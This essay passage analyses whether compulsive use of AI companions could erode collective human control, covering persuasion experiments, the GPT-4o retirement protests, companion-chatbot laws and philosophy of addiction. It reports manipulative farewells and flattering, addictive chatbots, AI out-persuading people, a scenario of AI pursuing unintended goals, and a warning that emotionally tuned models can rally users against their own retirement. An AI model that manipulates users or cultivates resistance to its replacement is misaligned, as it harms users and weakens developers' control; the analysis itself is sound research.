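In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). A parent who dislikes a school can move her child or speak up at a meeting. Each response makes the other more effective. For example, the head teacher listens more carefully to a parent who could leave.

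Dependence first weakens people's ability to leave a service. A man who cannot get through a weekend without his AI companion can't credibly threaten to cancel his subscription. Boycotts fail for the same reason, because they need many people to leave at once. Suppose a company earns £10 a month from each of a million users, and an unpopular change, such as selling their conversations to advertisers, would bring in another £1 million a month. If 15 per cent of users leave in protest, the company loses £1.5 million a month and drops the change. But if two thirds of users are unable to leave, and 15 per cent of the others do, it loses only £500,000 and goes ahead, so even users who could leave lose the protection a boycott would have given them.

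Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had switched to lorries, and public money covered the railways' losses. A chatbot company might likewise lose its most critical users early and hear few complaints from those who stayed.

However, people who depend on AI can still protest loudly. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model to which some users had become attached, and they objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A politician watching would have concluded that restricting a chatbot loses votes. Under the addiction argument, then, the greater danger is that people will use their remaining influence to keep the product, rather than that they will fall silent.

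Leaving one company is also much easier than giving up AI. Most smokers who can't quit can still change brands, which limits what any one tobacco company can charge. If users could take their companion's memory to a rival, even an addict could punish a company for selling his secrets by switching. Competition wouldn't help against a fault that all the products shared, and the most likely one is that they are hard to stop using.

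### A vote on a midnight limit

Voting gives people influence that does not depend on how they behave as customers. Suppose a country holds a referendum on shutting down companion chatbots between midnight and six in the morning. Sixty per cent of its voters use them so heavily that the first few weeks would feel like withdrawal. If four in five of the other voters support the limit, they make up 32 per cent of the electorate. The proposal then needs just over 18 more percentage points, or about three in ten of the dependent voters.

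A typical dependent voter has the same problem as the student who kept meaning to go to bed. If the limit starts tomorrow, the difficult first weeks matter more to her than a year of better sleep, so she votes no. If it starts in two years, both are far off and the better sleep matters more to her, so she votes yes.

Not everyone weighs things as she does. Suppose that 20 per cent of dependent voters would support an immediate limit and 50 per cent a delayed one. The immediate limit fails with 32 + 12 = 44 per cent of the vote, while the delayed one passes with 32 + 30 = 62 per cent. Two years later, in the week before the limit starts, dependent voters again face an immediate loss, and support drops back to 44 per cent. If opponents can force a second vote then, the country repeals a law that most voters had sincerely wanted, relapsing like the Reddit user who deletes her app and downloads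 it again.

The example depends heavily on the 60 per cent figure. If support within each group stayed the same, an immediate limit would pass whenever fewer than half of voters were dependent. If only 3 per cent were dependent, the same as the rate of gambling problems among gamblers, the limit would win easily even if every dependent voter opposed it. A small group that cares intensely can still defeat a larger one that hardly cares, especially if an industry pays for its campaign. But this is ordinary lobbying, which democracies sometimes overcome.

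Referendum campaigns usually have to find their audience. The companies in this example would already be talking to most of the electorate every night.

### What AI persuasion can already do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large test of AI persuasion, with four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

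The human persuaders had every encouragement. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
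|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, with a tool that showed what it would have written in their place. They remained about four points behind. Slowing the AI down made a much bigger difference. When it had to write around 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters did, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were largely unable to tell which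 claims were false. This suggests the AI won by supplying more material, and there is no sign that it had found a special weakness in the human mind.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

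Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of them rated the same proposals. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

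A companion that talks to someone every night could repeat a political message, so it would depend less on timing than a campaign that reaches people once. If the effect faded at a steady rate, a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months would mean losing about 17 per cent of what remained each month. A chatbot that raised the subject monthly, and only restored the original effect each time, would keep the shift above 10 points indefinitely. This is the clearest way compulsive use could add to AI's influence, but nobody has shown that repetition works like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research. Their participants had also agreed to take part for pay and had no earlier relationship with the persuader. A user might trust a companion's politics more than a stranger's, or might feel betrayed when it started to campaign.

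### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual disempowerment scenario is unlikely because most people in it put up little resistance. He argues that the feedback loops in such scenarios only make things worse, whereas real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, since Europe, China and the United States already govern AI differently. If enough people believe warnings about disempowerment, they might even prevent it.

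He expects AI to divide people. Some will grow attached to it or earn their living from it, and become what he calls "AI-loyalists". Others will experience reactance, the urge to recover a freedom they feel someone is taking away, and organise against it. Addiction could strengthen either side. A user who can't imagine life without her AI companion would probably defend it, but many of the Reddit users who described their own addiction hated it and wanted it to end. People like them might be the most determined campaigners for limits.

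People could resist, though, and still lose control, as the machine-breakers did when they failed to get rid of the looms. Jedlička accepts that an uprising can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it, and he doesn't claim to predict which side would win. His criticism makes an unopposed decline in human control seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would end up in control after a conflict.

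Davidson argues that society could correct itself through imitation. People whom AI exploits will visibly lose money and status, he says, while people who choose things that help them flourish will do well. Others, including the next generation, will copy the people who do well. Something similar happened with smoking in rich countries, where cigarettes lost much of their glamour, but it took decades and began only after researchers had shown that smoking kills. People also need examples to copy. If nearly everyone at a school uses the same AI companion in the same way, no child there will see how much better life might be without it.

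### Who would gain the lost influence

Influence that people lose may go to other people or to AI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps that disagree about who or what would gain power. The first expects whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first to dominate everyone else. The second expects AI to escape human control, either suddenly or by gradually taking over people's roles. The third expects AI to replace much human work while people remain owners and consumers in a familiar kind of economy, though a few may become extremely powerful.

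Addiction most obviously benefits the companies and states that control the supply. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. The richest campaigns could buy the best systems, and even if everyone had access to the same systems, the companies that build them could decide which positions those systems can be used to argue for. A government that controlled a popular chatbot could do this too, and could also threaten to cut off access in a troublesome region. This power has limits, because carrying out the threat would anger millions of people and some of them would overcome their addiction.

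In this case humanity would not literally have lost control, because some people would still have it. Most people would not, and they would count as disempowered under the definition used here. Davidson thinks outcomes like this are the real danger. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals. He questions how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would end up powerless, since they could ask a truthful AI where their rivalry was heading, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement.

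AI systems could gain influence without plotting to. Davidson tries to construct the strongest argument for this and finds it more convincing than he expected. In his story, about 20 companies build advanced models, and hundreds of others adapt them for sale. The sellers offer subtly addictive AI that flatters people into using it more. Most customers don't want to hear that anything is wrong, so truthful products lose customers. Gradually people come to accept that AI systems may spend resources on their own projects, even worthless ones such as making paperclips. The story requires AI systems to have goals their developers did not intend, so Davidson regards it as a problem of faulty AI more than a separate kind of risk.

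Dependence on AI might also leave nobody in control. Suppose five companies sell companion apps, and the head of one removes the messages its chatbot uses to keep people from leaving. Her customers move to the other four companies, her investors replace her, and her successor restores the messages. None of the five heads can change what the market rewards, even by closing her own company, and a regulator may hesitate because a rival country isn't regulating its apps. One contributor to the discussion in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that people close to AI development already overestimate how much they control it.

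Formal authority can outlast real power. British ministers still govern in the name of a king who makes almost none of their decisions. But English kings knew they were losing power, because they lost it through a civil war, an execution and a revolution. For influence to disappear with nobody gaining it, the people at the top would have to miss the warning signs or fail to agree on a response, even with a great deal to lose. Compulsive use might explain why the public did nothing, but not why the few who could still act would give up their own power, unless they were addicted too.

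### Whether addiction adds anything

Addiction can look redundant, since Kulveit and colleagues need only competition and cheap machines for people to lose their influence.

Davidson offers the best reply to the concern that people would lose control. He argues that after AI arrived, people would still own companies and land, could tax AI's earnings at more than half, and could decide as consumers which culture succeeds. But these protections work only if people use them, for example by voting for the tax or turning off a programme. Widespread compulsive use of AI would make that less likely, just when people had lost their older protections.

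How much this matters depends on how likely widespread addiction is. As an invented example, suppose that machines have replaced most workers, and that people have a 70 per cent chance of regaining their influence if few are addicted to AI and a 50 per cent chance if most are. If the chance of most people becoming addicted is 5 per cent, addiction raises the overall chance of permanently losing that influence by only one percentage point (5 per cent of the 20-point difference). If addiction rates were anything like those for gambling, addiction would add a little to the much larger risk from economic replacement.

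*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* defends the gradual disempowerment argument against critics who focus on the economy. It says that even very capable researchers tend to accept the argument's economic step and then avoid its consequences for the state and culture, perhaps by returning to the details of the economic model. Addiction is mostly a cultural issue, so an analysis limited to the economy would miss anything it adds to the risk.

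### Whether there was any control to lose

A sceptic can reasonably say that humanity cannot lose control of its future because it never had any. For most of history, most people had no say in how they were governed. No one decided to have an industrial revolution, and governments have known about climate change for decades without stopping it.

Control comes in degrees, however, and people have sometimes had a useful amount of it. After scientists discovered that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is now recovering. This required evidence, an agreement and manufacturers that complied with it. If humanity lost the ability to do this, it would have less control over its future, although even with that ability it has failed to prevent many wars.

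David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" in an interview that Wilbin summarised. He argued that it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, ordinary people gained their influence quite recently and could lose it when states stop needing them. Medieval peasants also had little control, but their descendants were able to gain more because kings depended on peasants for food and soldiers. People whom nobody needed might have no such way to gain control.

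The sceptic is right about the size of the loss, which should be measured against the muddled and partial control people have now. Comparing an AI-dependent future with a humanity that calmly chooses its own path exaggerates what is at stake.

### Whether AI could improve public decisions

AI might also give people more control than they have today. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested a system that helps small groups agree on a statement about a political question. Each person first writes an opinion. The AI drafts several statements and predicts how each member would rank them. The members read the leading drafts, criticise the best one, and choose between revised versions. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of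 human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards.

Davidson says that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions over to an AI that truly shares their aims could be a grave mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues see possible benefits even in AI persuasion. Cheap and capable advocacy could help a small charity compete with a rich one, and AI that provides a lot of information could leave voters better informed. The second benefit depends on the information being true, and accuracy varied widely between models in their experiments.

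These are good reasons not to treat every use of AI in government as a loss of control. A citizens' assembly relies on an AI mediator as a committee relies on its secretary, and can replace it. People in the trials also kept the tasks that matter most for control. They wrote the opinions, objected to the drafts and made the final choice, so they could say so if the system misunderstood them.

But the same system already predicts what each person will prefer, so a busy government might be tempted to skip the meetings and use only the predictions. The resulting statements might be just as popular at first, but if they stopped reflecting what people wanted, there would be no participants to point it out.

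## Whether a dependent society could change course

A country that has handed too much control to AI can still take it back if enough people want to and some of them know how. The loss of control would be existential only if every country failed to do this for a very long time. If one large country recovered, its teachers and officials could help others relearn what they had forgotten.

A society's dependence could be permanent only if its chance of recovering kept shrinking. If that chance stayed at 1 per cent a year, the probability that the society was still dependent after a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and after five centuries it would be below 1 per cent. The yearly chance might shrink if, for instance, the last people who could run a ministry without AI retired and trained no successors. If it started at 1 per cent and shrank by 3 per cent a year, to 0.97 per cent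 in the second year and so on, the society would have about a 72 per cent chance of never recovering.

If ten such societies each recover or fail independently, the chance that none ever recovers is under 4 per cent. But ten countries that rent the same models from the same few companies may well fail together, and then the chance would be much closer to 72 per cent. Recovery might also not last, because a country that gave up AI could fall behind rivals that kept it and become dependent again.

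### What could stop people turning back

A society could stay dependent on AI because people crave it, because switching off systems that do essential work would be disruptive, or because the people who sell and use those systems have the political power to keep them running.

Craving would lead people to vote against limits on AI or break them. But it usually fades once someone has stopped for long enough, and nobody is born craving chatbots. A society that kept companion apps away from its children for twenty years would have a generation of adults without the habit.

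Giving up AI can still be hard in practice even if nobody craves it. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and depend on a vast Machine for air, food and conversation. None of them understands the whole Machine any longer, and they die when it breaks down. A modern hospital could face a milder version of this problem if AI ran its records, staff rotas and prescriptions. Switching everything off at once might kill patients within a day. Doing it over five years, with paper forms and trained staff ready to take over, would be expensive but much safer. How hard it is to stop therefore depends partly on how much of the old system people have kept.

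Political power matters because a limit on AI would take a lot from a few companies and give everyone else a little each. The companies would have money to fight the limit and, unlike companies in most industries, millions of customers who might join them.

Removing one obstacle to changing course would leave the others in place. For example, a pill that ended all craving for chatbots would help a lonely man delete his app, but a hospital that depended on AI software still couldn't switch it off.

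### Smoking, drink, opium and games

Britain has largely given up smoking, which 82 per cent of its men did in 1948. About 45 per cent of adults in Great Britain smoked in 1974, and about one in ten did by 2024. The World Health Organization estimates that the share of adults worldwide who use tobacco fell from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth in 2024. Governments taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising (Britain took cigarette adverts off television in 1965) and banned smoking indoors (England did so in 2007). Most smokers wanted to quit, so many supported these measures. There was also no practical obstacle, since no hospital or tax office needed cigarettes to function. Even so, the decline took more than half a century, and the tobacco industry spent much of that time disputing the evidence of harm.

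American Prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. It banned making, transporting and selling alcohol, though not drinking it. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent. The law reduced drinking but lost public support. Millions of people saw nothing wrong with drinking, criminals supplied them, and in the Depression governments wanted the tax revenue back.

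China suppressed opium twice. In 1906 the imperial government ordered an end to the trade within ten years, and Britain agreed to cut its exports from India by a tenth each year. Poppy growing fell sharply. After 1916 the central government lost control of the provinces, and warlords brought the crop back because they could tax it to pay their soldiers. The Communist government began a second campaign in February 1950. It estimated that China had 20 million users, nearly 4 per cent of the population, and within about three years it had almost wiped out opium smoking. It replaced poppies with food crops, made users give up the drug, urged people to report their neighbours, and executed hundreds of dealers. Few democracies would accept such methods. Drug use returned in the 1980s as China reopened its borders.

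The warlords are the most worrying precedent for AI. They could have suppressed opium but needed the money it brought in, and a government that gets most of its tax revenue from AI companies would have a similar reason not to restrict them.

South Korea tried almost the same midnight limit on games as the one in the imaginary referendum. From November 2011 it barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and six in the morning. Some children borrowed their parents' identity numbers, many moved to phone games that the law didn't cover, and researchers found hardly any effect on sleep. The country dropped the rule at the start of 2022. China has gone further, and since September 2021 has allowed people under 18 to play online games only from eight to nine in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) studied an earlier Chinese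 limit, introduced in 2019, using records of more than seven billion hours of play. They found no evidence that heavy play declined, but their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed a decline among children.

Unlike cigarettes and vodka, AI is useful as well as attractive. That gives people a respectable reason to keep it, and someone trying to give up an AI companion may still have to use a chatbot at work every day. But opium is useful too. Doctors still depend on morphine, which comes from opium, and most countries control it with prescriptions. This approach can fail badly, as it did in the United States when companies marketed opioid painkillers too aggressively, but it shows that a society can restrict something addictive without banning it.

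A similar division might work for AI, because the Reddit users who described themselves as addicted mostly used chatbots for fiction and companionship. A country could restrict those uses and keep the software that reads X-rays. This would be harder with general chatbots such as GPT-4o, because the same model can correct a spreadsheet and role-play as someone's boyfriend.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

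OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o without notice. One Japanese user, who had cried all morning, compared the model to "a friend of my heart" (*The GPT-4o Shock*, 2025).

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days that month. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work, and some did both. Many people objected most to having the choice taken away. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), posts that called the change forced or imposed were twice as likely to demand rights such as consent.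 That sounds more like a customer's anger than an addict's craving, although someone could feel both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't infer from them what most users thought.

Within five days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored GPT-4o for paying customers. He promised only to watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep old models. According to Wu, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who used GPT-4o for comfort could therefore still select it, but might be switched to another model when they were most upset.

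The second withdrawal went differently. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Clubic points out that 0.1 per cent of 800 million users is 800,000 people. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that campaigners also disputed the percentage, arguing that ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025, which alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions, may also have motivated OpenAI, though it did not mention this motive.

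This time the protests failed. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and some users wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI still retired the model on the day it had announced. Two weeks later, about 30 people held a vigil outside its San Francisco offices with hundreds of paper cranes. By October 2026 the petition had 23,930 signatures, or about one for every 50,000 people who use ChatGPT each week. By then supporters had also lowered their demands from bringing the model back to publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least promising never to delete them.

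OpenAI gave organisations more time. Business and university customers could use GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Developers who had built it into their software kept it longer, and OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of the last general-purpose versions for 14 January 2027. The practical difficulty of switching therefore delayed OpenAI almost a year longer than users' affection for the model did.

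*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, even without intending to, which makes their attachment a safety problem. The August reversal supports the warning, since a fairly small group of paying customers made a large company change its mind within a week. But the model stayed in ChatGPT for only about six more months. Once OpenAI had given notice and prepared a substitute, it could ignore those customers. It has since made such retirements routine. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 despite complaints, and will generally retire models that are two generations old.

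The case is less reassuring about AI companionship as a whole, because OpenAI withdrew one product but offered its customers another. OpenAI also says that the protests directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth. The case doesn't show what would happen if a company or a government tried to take away warm chatbots altogether.

OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o because it had kept the weights private. If it had published them, as campaigners wanted, anyone with enough computing power could have run the model indefinitely. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, which would let it bring back a retired model without giving up control of it.

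### Laws on companion chatbots

China has the broadest rules. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must assess safety, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to children and elderly people. Article 13 also requires them to identify risks to users and respond promptly, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

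The rules affected the market before they came into force. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents. But 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules define key terms poorly, leave it unclear which companies they bind, and use too simple a test of who is vulnerable. They want providers to consider a user's mental state as well, since a lonely man of 40 may need more protection than a cheerful one of 80.

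California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has a similar but narrower law. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares American and Chinese approaches and concludes that American laws let users decide what relationships to have with AI and intervene only in extremes such as suicide, while China treats dependence itself as a problem.

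Age limits are spreading too. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to keep out children under 16, and the government said a month later that the companies had shut about 4.7 million accounts. That law doesn't cover chatbots, though separate Australian codes now restrict the sexual content that chatbots may show children. In November 2025 Character.AI, which was facing lawsuits from parents, stopped everyone under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Unlike the retirement of GPT-4o, this ended an entire kind of use for customers under 18, and the company stayed in business.

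No one yet knows whether any of this reduces compulsive use. China's rules are only months old. Starting in July 2027, companies covered by the Californian law must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but these reports will not show how many users had tried to stop and failed. Closed accounts are also weak evidence, because users can continue under someone else's identity, as the Korean children did with their parents' identity numbers.

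### Changing the product

A break reminder is the easiest change to make, but users would probably dismiss it easily too. OpenAI added reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and a draft of China's rules included one after two hours of continuous use. The student who wants to go to bed at midnight might benefit from a reminder, but he already knows it is late. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's smartphone experiment, the limits that worked were ones people set for themselves in advance. A chatbot could let users set similar limits and make them wait a day before undoing one.

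Companies could also remove features that keep people talking, such as manipulative farewells. A law against these farewells would protect companies that drop them from losing customers to competitors that still use them.

Another possibility is AI that doesn't converse, such as a button that translates a letter or checks a spreadsheet and has no name or personality. Some people already try to make chatbots more like this. One reader of a newsletter by the Center for Humane Technology instructed ChatGPT to leave out any language suggesting emotions or beliefs, because its friendly phrasing made it feel like a person. Fewer people would probably become attached to tools that don't converse, but such tools wouldn't stop deskilling.

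### Whether to regulate AI romance early

In 2023 Roman Leventov, a writer on AI, argued for acting against AI romance before it grew. He was about 75 per cent confident that AI partners, if left unregulated, would damage society as much as unregulated social media had. His central example is a young man who has trouble finding a girlfriend and tries an AI one because it sounds like fun. He stops looking for human partners. A year later he feels he is missing out and leaves the AI, but real dates seem dull and unreliable, and the technology has improved in the meantime, so he goes back to it.

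Leventov proposed barring AI partner companies from accepting new users under 30 until they had shown in long-term studies that their products did young people good. He allowed a few exceptions, such as people whose psychotherapist had recommended an AI partner. He thought later regulation would be much harder, because no government could simply shut down a service that millions of people were in love with. He also expected companies that tried to make their products less addictive to lose out to those that didn't.

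Some of the technology has arrived sooner than he was willing to predict. He was not confident that AI partners could hold live video calls within three years. In September 2026, Meta demonstrated an avatar that can talk and change its expression during a live video call, according to 量子位, though Meta was not presenting it as a romantic partner.

Kaj Sotala's *In Defence of Chatbot Romance* (2023) takes the opposite view. Sotala saw less reason to expect AI partners to replace human ones, since people want things from a human relationship that a chatbot can't give. A chatbot might even help someone who had been hurt to practise being close to another person. Some users report such benefits, including a commenter on the Center for Humane Technology's newsletter who said that an AI companion, which they had trained to disagree with them, had strengthened their human relationships. A therapist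 in the same discussion thought that companions were partly a symptom of people losing their communities, because they sell best where this has already happened.

Leventov replied to the claim that AI love is different in kind by pointing out that people fall in love through letters and messages alone. That shows how strong the feeling can be, but not how often it stops people from looking for a human partner, and the young man in his story is invented. But his case for acting early doesn't depend on the story being typical. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time the harm is clear, the technology has become hard to change.

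The retirement of GPT-4o suggests that late action may be easier than Leventov feared, at least for a company with a substitute ready. A ban on new users under 30 would also deprive many adults of something they value to prevent harm that has only been forecast. A weaker version of his proposal would keep the option of acting later. Companies could sell AI partners to adults if they let independent researchers follow users for several years and agreed in advance on what they would change if the results were bad.

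### Whether distant risks distract from present harms

Some critics think we should not discuss the end of human control at all while AI is already hurting people. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They argue that such speculation gets in the way of regulating AI's current harms, and they borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. They would rather study how AI is built into society now than imagine the worst it could do.

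The criticism partly applies to the addiction argument, which also relies on invented probabilities and an imagined distant outcome. But Bareis and colleagues mostly had in mind AI systems that escape control and seize power. The present problems they describe as neglected include the power of large technology companies and society's dependence on infrastructure those companies own. The addiction argument is about how bad these same problems could become.

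In three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, though, and one concern could still crowd out the other in a parliament, where time is limited.

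A rule against chatbots manipulating users who try to say goodbye would help teenagers get to bed on time and make compulsive use a little less common in thirty years. Letting researchers study heavy users, or letting people take their chat history to a rival company, would also help both now and in the long term.

Other measures would compete for money. A procedure for responding to suicidal users could save lives this year but would do almost nothing to preserve collective control. Making a tax office work without AI for one week a year would help keep recovery possible, but it would not help a lonely teenager and would frustrate people waiting for refunds.

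## Whether dependence that people accept is still a loss of control

In a hypothetical country, every adult knows what AI does for them and what they have given up in return. Nine in ten vote to let it run public services, plan the economy and keep them company. They are healthy, say they are happy, and vote the same way every time. It seems odd to say they have lost control of their future, since they appear to have used that control to choose this arrangement. Countries already give important decisions to bodies that voters cannot direct from day to day, such as independent central banks, and this is not generally considered a catastrophe. Overruling the nine in ten to protect their self-government would itself take that self-government away.

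This objection is mistaken because people can use their control in a way that ends it. A man who freely spends his last £100 on a concert ticket may enjoy the concert, but afterwards he has no money. A population could likewise make a free and sensible choice that it could never reverse. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting him choose. So popular approval doesn't show that people still have control. It might show that they are no worse off without it, in which case the last of the six conditions, real loss, would not hold. But some addicts approve of their addiction, so whether it shows this depends on where the approval comes from.

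### Willing and unwilling addicts

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) explains how someone can be addicted and approve of it. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open an app. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug. Sometimes a person wants a particular desire to move him to act, as when someone at his desk wants to act on his wish to work rather than his wish to chat. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He thinks a person's will is free if he can have the will he wants.

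Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always loses his struggle against it. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he would like to win. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and if his craving faded he would try to renew it. Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants the craving to move him. But his will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought about it. Sripada (2017) writes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that both the willing and the unwilling addict lack control, but they differ in whether their actions express who they are.

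The Reddit user who kept deleting her app and downloading it again was an unwilling addict. A nation of people like her would have lost control by its own standards. In a nation of wantons, people would spend their days with AI companions and never ask whether they wanted to. The objection is about a nation of willing addicts. They live as they want to, but only by luck, because they would go on living that way even if they came to hate it. From outside, they might look like a free people who happen to love AI. The difference would appear only if both groups changed their minds, because the free people would then use AI less and the addicts would not.

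A country can have something like a second-order volition when it votes on which of its desires to act on, as in the imaginary referendum on a midnight limit. If it votes for the limit and the limit holds, it is acting on the desire it wants to act on.

Frankfurt also considers a willing addict whose addiction someone else deliberately caused. He thinks the addict and the person who caused the addiction may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking. By the same reasoning, a company that hooked its customers would not be excused just because they came to love the product.

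Some philosophers doubt that addiction removes control at all. Savulescu and Foddy, in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, argue that addictive desires are just strong, ordinary appetites, and that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. This is a useful warning against treating every contented user as a patient. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson described how we sometimes stop arguing with a person and start seeing him as a problem to manage or treat. Someone who dismissed a whole nation's opinion as a symptom of addiction would be doing this to millions of people. But many of the Reddit users said they valued other things more than satisfying their addiction, and they kept relapsing anyway.

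Another difficulty is that a second-order desire is still only a desire. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson argued that what matters is whether people value what they desire. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing it. The distinction between desiring and valuing is useful for AI companions, because a user may enjoy wanting to talk to one without ever having judged that a life spent this way is worth living.

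### Counting satisfied desires

A chatbot company that gives its users what they want dozens of times a day may not be doing them much good. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) shows why with a thought experiment. Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injection gives no pleasure, and the desire is not unpleasant unless it goes unsatisfied for an hour, when it becomes very painful. But he promises you a supply for life, so you will be able to satisfy the desire at once every day.

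Some theories measure well-being by adding up a person's satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, and subtracting the unsatisfied ones. Suppose satisfying each morning's desire for an injection adds 10, and leaving your lasting wish not to be an addict unsatisfied subtracts 1,000. After a year the total is 3,650 minus 1,000, so by this measure Parfit seems to have made you much better off by addicting you. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to see what you have gained.

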